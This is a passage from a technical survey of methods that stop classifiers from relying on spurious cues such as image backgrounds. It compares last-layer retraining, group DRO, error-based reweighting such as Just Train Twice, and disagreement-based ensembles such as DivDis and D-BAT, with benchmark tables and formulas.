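2. Discard its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression on a small set that contains equally many examples from each group.

The balanced set came from the validation data. Because it was small compared with the number of features, a penalty was added to push the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and the result was averaged over ten random balanced subsets. The table compares worst-group accuracies, using published figures for group DRO.

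| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, by 5 on CivilComments and by less than 1 on MultiNLI.

Building a small balanced set can require labelling many more images than the set contains. In Waterbirds, one bird in twenty has a mismatched background. Annotators would have to check about 4,000 backgrounds in data like this to find 100 mismatched pictures of each class, enough for a balanced set of 400 images. They would have to check fewer if someone could deliberately photograph or search for the rare cases.

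Refitting one layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so the high scores imply that ordinary training had produced usable features of the bird and that the old final layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any mismatched pictures scored 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the original ones.

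These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned some of their bird features before training on Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the class. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images, a network with a new last layer performed almost as well as one trained on the vehicles alone.

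The method failed when the digit always matched the vehicle in training. The new layer did about as well as one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which classified 61.4% of the vehicles correctly, so the first network had learned almost nothing about vehicles. When handwritten 7s and 9s replaced the vehicles, a new layer reached 99% even though the two cues had always agreed in training, compared with 92.5% for the digits-only network. A balanced set can therefore be used to select the right cue when the training data don't distinguish between them, but only if the network has learned both.

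The main problem can also lie in the layers before the last one. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard network followed the shape in 21.4% of such images. Refitting its last layer on images with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Making the representation independent of the shortcut

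Makar and colleagues use style labels to change the features themselves. In their model, the class Y and a style variable V are correlated, though neither causes the other, and both influence the input. Y affects the input only through the content X*, which can in principle be recovered from the input. They aim for a predictor whose expected loss stays the same under any change in the relation between Y and V that leaves the class frequencies fixed.

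The method begins by weighting each example by

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v).

Class and style are independent in the weighted data. For Waterbirds, the weights are 14.7 for a waterbird on land, 5.2 for a landbird on water, 0.78 for a landbird on land and 0.27 for a waterbird on water. Unlike sampling every group equally, the weighting keeps each class's original share, so 23% of the weighted examples are still waterbirds.

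Training then minimises

Σ u_i × loss_i + α × MMD²(features when V = 0, features when V = 1).

The second term is the maximum mean discrepancy used to align domains, but here it compares features across style values and uses the same weights. Without the weights, the penalty would suppress content. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the water scenes and 2% of the land scenes contain a waterbird, so a feature that perfectly identified the bird type would differ sharply between the two backgrounds. After weighting, the share is 23% on both backgrounds, and the penalty no longer discourages that feature.

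Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor for the weighted distribution depends only on X* and has the same expected loss under every shift of this kind. Weighting alone would therefore be enough with unlimited data. With limited data, the penalty helps by ruling out predictors that depend on style while keeping the best stable one. For a linear model, let Δ be the average change in the input between the two style values. Keeping the discrepancy below τ limits the model's weight in that direction to τ/‖Δ‖. In partly simulated tests, combining weighting with the penalty gave better and more stable results than using either alone.

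The guarantee covers only combinations of class and style that occur in the training data. If the data contain no waterbirds on land, the formula for that combination's weight divides by zero. Missing combinations become a serious problem when there are several shortcuts. One could treat each combination of style values as a single value of V and apply the same method, but many combinations may have few examples or none.

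### Unknown style variables and mismatched groups

All these methods require someone to know which style variable the model wrongly relies on. For example, labelling the backgrounds in Waterbirds does not stop a model from relying on a camera mark that nobody has noticed.

Even when the style variables are known, having several of them is also hard to handle, because each one multiplies the number of groups. Two classes and ten yes-or-no style variables make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups. Spread evenly over them, the 4,795 Waterbirds images would give about two images per group. CivilComments has eight yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a comment mentions a particular identity, which would give 512 groups. Its standard evaluation instead uses 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of identity and class. A comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups, so the evaluation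 can miss a failure that occurs only when both appear together.

Group DRO can also fail when its groups don't match the shortcut. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with two groups of equal size, in which both style values are equally common. The table shows how often examples belong to class 1.

| Training group | Style value 0 | Style value 1 |
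|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 50% |

If group A gets a weight of q and group B gets 1 − q, the share of examples in class 1 is 50q% for style value 0 and (50 + 50q)% for style value 1. The difference is 50 percentage points for every q. Changing q moves one share closer to 50% and the other away from it by the same amount, so group DRO cannot remove the spurious correlation.

Zhou and colleagues then divided CelebA into two groups to create a similar conflict. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with the correct four groups and 42.9% with the mismatched two, only slightly above the 40.1% of ordinary training. A less contrived test used tweets labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. When the groups were based on dialect but not label, group DRO scored 35.2% on the worst group, about the same as ordinary training's 34.3%. Drawing tweets equally often from each dialect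 did worse, at 26.1%.

Their remedy also gives more weight to high-loss examples within each group. It reached 82.9% with the mismatched CelebA groups and 48.4% on the tweets grouped by dialect, although they still used the correct groups on validation data to choose among models. Weighting examples by loss is a step towards methods that infer the groups from a model's errors.

Sagawa and colleagues had reported that group DRO tolerated some imperfect groups. The two findings are compatible because group DRO depends on whether some mixture of the groups breaks the link between style and class, and groups with a modest number of errors can still allow this.

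### A comparison with very few rare examples

The rarest group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with far fewer images per rare group. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight from each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two from each. They trained a small network from scratch in the ordinary way, then applied each method to that same network.

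Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they included methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. RR-ClArC uses style labels to find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the style variable, then penalises sensitivity to changes along that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to edit each picture until the network changes its prediction. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edit changed only style, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label.

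The table shows average accuracy over the four groups, with correct style labels for every method that needs them. In the first four datasets, style matches the class in 98% of the training images.

| Task; style variable | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
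| Smiling or not; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue; hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. In a second version of the tissue data, where only one group was rare, CFKD brought no improvement, while a new last layer raised the average from 75.4% to 81.8%.

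The conditions were unfavourable to the older methods. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the last layer on held-out data, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. In most cases they used 32 images that the network already classified perfectly, which left almost no error to correct. On the follicle data, which had 93 images per group, fitting the last layer gained 10 points. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that had already memorised the rare examples.

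CFKD also had an advantage over the other methods because a network trained on balanced data, and therefore without the bias, made the judgements in place of a human expert. A real expert would have to make 4,000 judgements to review four edits for each of 1,000 images, whereas labelling the style of the same images would take 1,000 labels. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. The study gives stronger evidence that eight rare examples are too few for group DRO and last-layer retraining than it does that CFKD would win in general.

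### Style labels from a machine

When the style variable is known, a classifier can do much of the labelling. Zhou and colleagues had no dialect labels for their tweets, so they used an existing classifier to predict them. With groups based on predicted dialect and class, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 56.0%. The test groups were also based on that classifier's predictions, so the score would not reveal the classifier's systematic errors.

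Spread Spurious Attribute, another method in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, uses a small set with style labels to predict style labels for the training set. With the same labelled validation data, it had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining on CelebA (89.8% vs. 88.3%) and MultiNLI (76.6% vs. 74.7%), lower on Waterbirds (89.0% vs. 92.9%), and about the same on CivilComments.

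If nobody knows the style variable, the labelling method has to find it too. Delzer and Bender tried Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which maps how much each part of an image contributed to the network's prediction, then clusters similar maps. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a shortcut. The labels were almost perfect when the style variable was the brightness of a plain background, but SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In the watermark data, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

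The process also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps and drew the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. On the follicle data, using SpRAy's labels instead of the correct ones lowered group DRO's average from 79.2% to 73.5%, only a point above the uncorrected network. Last-layer retraining's average fell from 82.7% to 76.1%.

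Some of SpRAy's clusters reflected a different style variable from the one Delzer and Bender planned to correct. In the portraits, SpRAy often separated people by background colour instead of gender. In one version of the tissue data, it picked out images with a black bar across them instead of those with the hospital's colour cast. The bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, so it was also a possible shortcut, but they couldn't test a correction because the dataset had no labels for it.

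## Inferring the hidden groups from a model's own behaviour

It is easier to infer the groups from a model's mistakes than from explanation maps, because finding the mistakes requires only class labels. A network that relies on the background misclassifies ducks in forests, so a list of its training errors should contain many of the rare examples. Developers can use this list in place of style labels, for instance to reweight the data.

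### Why mistakes might reveal the groups

The approach assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the content. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested when this happens by swapping which of two properties the network had to predict. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. They then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the colour. The test images paired every digit with every colour equally often.

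| Task | Misleading property | Accuracy after skewed training | Accuracy after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | Type of image corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Type of image corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation was equally strong in both directions, but it did serious harm only when the misleading property was the easier one to learn. In those cases, the loss on images that fit the correlation soon fell close to zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only later.

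Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this in a simplified model of a neural network. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the style and content features, and let α be the share of training images in which they agree. The network learns style first if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

If the background is strong enough relative to the bird, the expected loss early in training is above log 2, the loss of a coin flip, for every exception and below it for every other image. The background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird when α is 95%, as in Waterbirds, but more than twice as strong when α is 75%. Fazla and Hashemi also fed a network the birds and backgrounds of Waterbirds separately during training, and its outputs settled much sooner for the backgrounds than for the birds.

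The difference in loss does not last. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has fitted the shortcut, images that follow the shortcut contribute little to further learning, so the exceptions gain influence. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 99% on the 4,555 Waterbirds images with a matching background (the majority) and 5% on the 240 others (the minority). With the usual logistic loss, an image's influence on the network's output is one minus that probability. The majority's total influence is about 46 and the minority's is 228. A large network eventually fits the minority too, leaving no training errors to identify it.

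### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this premise into a simple method.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it fits all the data.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Put λ copies of each listed example and one copy of every other example into a new training set.
4. Train a second network on this set in the ordinary way.

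Suppose the first network misclassifies 150 of the 240 minority images and 60 of the 4,555 majority images. With λ = 50, the minority images count as 150 × 50 + 90 = 7,590 images and the majority images as 60 × 50 + 4,495 = 7,495. The minority's share of the training weight rises from 5% to about 50%, even though the list of misclassified images omits 90 minority images and 29% of its entries are majority images.

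The real list for Waterbirds was less accurate. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of its entries. The reported rates imply about 257 entries, more than half of them waterbirds on water, where the background matches the class. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group made almost no difference, so the method depends on the mix of groups in the list, not the particular images.

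The first network had to train for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and shorter or longer training gave a less useful list. Updating the list every 10 passes while the second network trained lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%. Developers use group-labelled validation data to choose the stopping point and λ.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from the same paper. Group DRO had true group labels for the training set.

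| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It closed the smallest share of the gap on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up only 2.2% of the list. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

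### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, the earlier method by Nam and colleagues, trains both networks at the same time and exaggerates the first one's bias. If p is the probability that the first network gives to the correct class, its loss is

(1 − p^q)/q.

This multiplies the usual gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so training gives more weight to examples that are already easy for the network.

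The second network weights each example by

loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network).

Suppose the second network gives the label "duck" a probability of 50% for each of two pictures of ducks. If the first network gives that label 99% for the duck on a lake and 5% for the duck in a forest, the pictures' weights are 0.01 and 0.81. Unlike the list in Just Train Twice, these weights vary between examples and change throughout training.

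The method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4% when colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images. Group DRO, which had colour labels, reached 59.7%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as a form of "be different" supervision, because the second model has to differ from a deliberately biased first model. This helps only if the first model relies on the wrong feature.

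### Environment inference

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) starts with an ordinarily trained reference model and leaves it unchanged. It then divides the training data into two artificial domains so that the penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is as large as possible for that model. Finally, it trains a new model on these domains with IRM or group DRO.

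If the reference model used only the background in Waterbirds, the ideal split would put the 4,555 majority images in one domain and the 240 minority images in the other. The background would always predict the right class in the first domain and the wrong class in the second, while the bird would be reliable in both. For a very confident reference model, separating its errors from its correct predictions is one way to maximise the penalty, and EIIL found this split on CivilComments. EIIL and Just Train Twice can therefore start from the same errors. Just Train Twice gives them a fixed extra weight, whereas EIIL passes the errors and the correct predictions as two domains to a method that needs domain labels.

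On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 68.4% accuracy with the domains EIIL inferred and 65.5% with the original ones. The link between colour and label differs only modestly between the original domains, whereas EIIL searches for domains between which it differs most. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO trained with the true groups.

### Group discovery in 2026

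In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for the groups after training has finished, which removes the need to choose a stopping point. The method blurs every training image and records whether the network's predicted class changes. It then splits each class by whether the prediction changed and retrains, drawing equally from the four resulting sets.

Blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The remaining gap is unsurprising, because only 169 of the 462 images whose predictions changed belonged to minority groups. Based on the reported rates, the minority groups' share of the training draws rose from 5% to about 22%, whereas using the true groups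 would raise it to 50%.

Kumar's explanation is that the network memorises minority images one by one, which makes its predictions for them fragile. But the blur removes fine detail and preserves coarse colours, so it would also change predictions that properly depend on the bird. If so, the test might fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a watermark. The evidence so far is one training run on one dataset with one blur strength.

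*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into the classifier. Its neural classification tree starts with one output per class. After a round of training, it splits each output into an "easy" one for the examples it classified correctly and a "hard" one for the rest, then trains again. At test time, the output with the highest score determines the class and indicates the likely group. On Waterbirds, the hard outputs captured 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land.

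The tree needs no group labels, even for choosing its depth. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ordinary training. But on a version of MNIST where the hidden minority was a rare digit, the tree scored 93.7%, no better than ordinary training's 93.9%.

Fazla and Hashemi use two networks to select training data. The first concentrates on images with low loss, which should make it learn the background. The second trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its outputs, so it gains little by learning the background again. Each network scores every image for difficulty, and the method uses both scores to choose a small, varied subset. Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds chosen this way improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

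*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each image's features with the average features of its own class and of the other class. It then splits the training set into two domains, with the half that fits its own class less well in the first and the other half in the second. Only 5% of Waterbirds images are in the minority, so the first domain can be at most 10% minority. The method then penalises differences between the domains, saves several versions of the network, and fits a new last layer to each on group-labelled validation data. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average of 87.0% was 3.1 points above the best published result with the same access to labels.

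This is weak evidence for the way ProME infers groups, because most of the robustness in the paper's controlled comparison on Waterbirds comes from the new last layer.

| Variant | Before new last layer | After new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split by fit to class | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No penalty between domains | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split by a separate, fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

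Results for an older method, XRM, give stronger support for inferred groups. As Garg and colleagues describe it, XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for confident mistakes that each makes on the other half. A network cannot have memorised images it did not train on, so its mistakes remain informative. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, XRM followed by group DRO averaged 83.1% over the same three datasets without any group labels, compared with 83.4% for group DRO with true labels.

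### When the content is easier to learn

If the network learns the content first, its mistakes no longer reveal the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this by reducing the label noise in Colored MNIST. If only 5% of labels are wrong and colour matches the recorded label 85% of the time, the reference model learns the digit, and its mistakes are the mislabelled images. Separating those images from the rest gives one domain in which the digit always predicts the label and another in which it never does, while colour matches the label 85% of the time in both. IRM would therefore rely on colour and ignore the digit.

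In their experiment, EIIL failed when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, although ordinary training did well. With a reference model built to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. The inference step can therefore find the right split, but only if someone supplies a reference model with the right bias.

The features a network relies on also depend on how much data it is trained on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows, once the better predictions justify the added complexity. Networks followed this pattern on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark. A first model trained on a large dataset may therefore already use some of the content, which would make its errors less informative about the shortcut.

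One response is to make the first model more biased. Creager and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds with partly trained reference models. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) describes a variant that removes suspected minority examples before training the first model. When content is easier to learn than style, ordinary training arguably needs little help, and Just Train Twice with λ = 1 is ordinary training. But developers still have to recognise this situation, and they cannot tell from the training errors alone whether the model has learned content or style.

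### When the mistakes are wrong labels

A network that has learned a shortcut also appears to be wrong on mislabelled examples. Suppose that 10% of Waterbirds labels are flipped at random after the backgrounds are in place, and that the first network always predicts the class that matches the background. Its errors would include 216 correctly labelled minority images and about 456 mislabelled majority images. If each were copied 50 times, about 60% of the weighted training data would have the wrong label for the bird. Using fewer copies (a smaller λ) would do less damage but would also give the correctly labelled minority images less weight.

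*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of label noise. AFR refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
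|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Group DRO had group labels for the training set and still failed, so inferring the groups is not the only problem. Any method that concentrates on high losses can concentrate on mislabelled examples.

Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, compares training images with correctly labelled validation images from the minority groups, using features from a pretrained network rather than the loss. It measures how well each training image fits the validation images of its recorded class using optimal transport, which finds the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" gets a low weight even if it is on land, because it does not resemble the validation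 waterbirds. When 60% of the labels in the minority groups were wrong, POTER reached 78.3%, while KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%.

This reply requires someone to label the groups in the validation set, which gives up part of the original aim. It also requires features that represent the bird well. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images that two networks treated as similar mainly because of their backgrounds, even though the birds looked very different. POTER's results suggest that its features were good enough on this dataset, but they may not be on others.

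### When there are several shortcuts

The first model's errors mainly reveal the shortcut it used. Suppose a camera mark also matches the class in 95% of the images, independently of the background within each class. Giving images with a mismatched background half of the total training weight makes the background useless as a cue. But the mark still matches the class 95% of the time, so the second model can rely on it instead.

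*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of methods based on training dynamics, and warns that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Its method handles several shortcuts but needs group labels during training. Many experiments would not reveal this problem. Delzer and Bender, for example, considered only one style variable at a time, although they acknowledge that several can be active at once.

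One result in favour of this approach is that Just Train Twice came within a point of group DRO on CivilComments, which has eight style variables. However, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO on that dataset. Another option is to repeat the search after each correction, as the classification tree does. Garg and colleagues tried a third round of training but mainly found a finer division of the same groups, so it is unclear whether repetition would uncover a second shortcut.

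### When no example breaks the correlation

Garg and colleagues give a formula for the share of minority examples among a first model's errors. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which style matches the class, and let ε be the rate at which the model departs from the style cue in a two-class problem. Then

minority share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ε at 2%, the minority makes up 72% of the errors when ρ is 95%, 33% when ρ is 99%, and 5% when ρ is 99.9%. When ρ is 100%, every error is an unusual or mislabelled majority example, and giving the errors more weight does not help to separate content from style.

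Defenders can reply that perfect correlations are uncommon and that a few exceptions may be enough. In the digit experiment by Nam and colleagues, only 0.5% of the training images (about 300 of MNIST's 60,000) broke the correlation, yet accuracy rose by 28 points. If the training set has no exceptions, developers can use unlabelled images in which the two cues disagree.

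## Training several classifiers that disagree, then choosing

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed the mismatched pictures from the Waterbirds training set, so that content and style agreed on every labelled example. Methods that give more weight to rare examples then had no rare examples to weight, and their accuracy on the worst group was below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

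| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.5% | 7.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.6% | 26.5% |
| Group DRO | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| DivDis | 87.6% | 82.4% |

Lee and colleagues propose DivDis, which trains two classifiers to fit the labels but make different predictions on unlabelled target images, then uses a few target labels to choose between them. DivDis had an advantage over the methods it was compared with, because they had no unlabelled images. But choosing between two ordinarily trained networks reached only 36.0% accuracy on the worst group, so most of the gain came from training the classifiers to differ.

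### An example with 100 unlabelled images

Suppose every labelled picture shows a bird on its usual background, and developers also have 100 unlabelled pictures, half of which show waterbirds. A network has two heads, final layers that share one representation. One head has learned to classify pictures by the bird and the other by the background.

| Unlabelled pictures | Number | Bird head | Background head |
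|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on its usual background | 70 | Correct | Correct |
| Waterbird on land | 15 | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | 15 | Landbird | Waterbird |

Both heads classify the first 70 pictures correctly, so labelling those would not help developers choose between the heads. The heads disagree on the other 30, and with only two classes, exactly one head is right about each. If an annotator correctly labels a duck in a forest "waterbird", the background head is wrong. Developers can discard that head and keep the one that classifies all 100 pictures correctly.

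DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' outputs differ and requests labels for those at the top, usually 16 of them. If developers chose pictures at random instead, they would need nine labels for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 30. Lee and colleagues also prove a general bound for random labels. To pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

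m = 2 log(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For this example, with δ = 5%, the bound gives 98 labels. It is so much higher than nine because it allows for the best head making errors too.

A person can sometimes choose between heads without target labels. Using images that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck, Lee and colleagues mapped which parts of a training image influenced each head. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the vehicle should determine the class could choose the second head.

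### How DivDis separates the heads

For two heads with predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, training minimises

classification losses on source data + λ₁ I(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) + λ₂ × penalty on class frequencies.

The last term is optional. It stops a head from assigning every target image to the same class. The middle term is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled images,

I(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

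where p(a, b) is the share of images on which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b. It is zero when the predictions are statistically independent, so that one head's prediction does not help in guessing the other's.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that reverses the background head's answers disagrees with it on every picture but still relies on the background. In the example, mutual information is 0.69 for two identical heads, 0.69 for two opposite heads, and 0.08 for the bird head and the background head. However, two heads that disagreed on 50 of the 100 pictures could reach zero, so the penalty favours more disagreement than the 30 mismatched pictures justify.

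Unlike last-layer retraining, the penalty also changes the shared representation, which may help the network learn a cue that ordinary training would neglect. On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without mismatched training examples, DivDis with four target labels did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

DivDis also performed well under a natural shift between hospitals. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for tumour detection, it reached 90.4% accuracy at a new hospital. The next-best method in the comparison reached 86.7%, and the alignment methods CORAL and DANN reached 77.9% and 68.4%.

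### Training for disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time. Diversity-By-disAgreement Training (D-BAT) trains a first model in the ordinary way and freezes it. The second model then minimises its classification loss plus α times the average over unlabelled images of

−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models are 99% confident, the penalty is 0.02 for an image on which they disagree and 3.92 for one on which they agree.

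Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with two cues that always agree in training. If the first model uses one cue and the unlabelled data contain only examples where the cues conflict, the second model learns to use the other cue alone.

In one experiment, each image paired a handwritten digit with a coat or dress, and in training each digit always appeared with the same garment. When the digits were paired with the clothes at random, ordinary training classified 52.9% of the clothes correctly, while D-BAT reached 94.8%. D-BAT still reached 89.0% when its unlabelled images showed other kinds of clothing. With cars and trucks in place of clothes, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

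Training several models this way takes more compute than training one. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) says it requires a lot of computation. DivDis reduces the compute needed by sharing one network between the heads, so each training step takes about twice the usual compute.

The second model can also disagree in an unhelpful way. If all the unlabelled pictures are darker than the training pictures, it could classify bright pictures by their background and reverse its answer in dark ones, which would satisfy both parts of the objective without using the bird. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new cue.

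### The mix of unlabelled images

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make a more general criticism in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They found that each method works best with a particular share of conflicting images, about 50% for DivDis and 100% for D-BAT.

They demonstrate the reason with points on a plane, where the correct class depends on horizontal position and the misleading cue is vertical position. When the cues conflict on every unlabelled point, D-BAT's second model learns the correct rule. A version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other learns a diagonal boundary that misclassifies half the points, because independence requires the two models to agree on half of them. When the cues conflict on half the points, DivDis learns the correct rule, and D-BAT learns the exact opposite of the misleading rule, even though this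 contradicts the training labels.

On images that joined digits to vehicles, the wrong mix lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and tuning the weight on disagreement did not make up for it. The effect was much smaller for hair colour and gender in CelebA.

| Share of unlabelled portraits with conflicting cues | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
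| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

For these portraits, having some conflicting examples mattered far more than having the ideal proportion of them. Still, DivDis achieved its Waterbirds result under favourable conditions. Lee and colleagues used the standard validation images as unlabelled data, and because the backgrounds in that set are balanced, bird and background are independent, as the penalty assumes.

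### The pretrained model

Disagreement alone does not lead to the right rule, because a flexible network can fit the training labels and still label new images in almost any way. For 1,024 test images, a proof by Benoit and colleagues implies that there is a set of 2,047 rules that all fit the training labels, though any two agree on at most half the test images and none is right on more than half. Whether two heads are enough to find the correct rule therefore depends on which rules the network learns most easily.

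Pretraining has a large effect on how well these methods work. On Waterbirds, starting from weights trained on ImageNet instead of random ones raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3% and D-BAT's from 25.3% to 59.1%. Switching from the best pretrained model to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and none of them was best on both datasets tested.

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training images. With D-BAT, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% using one set and 55.4% using the other, while a convolutional network scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

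Adding more heads did not close these gaps. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of D-BAT's second-best model stayed at 57.1% as the number of models rose from two to five. But more heads can help when there are more cues to find. Lee and colleagues trained on images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the class. Moving from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number picture from 66.5% to 75.1%. On the hardest picture, where guessing gives 50%, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%.

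### Selective disagreement

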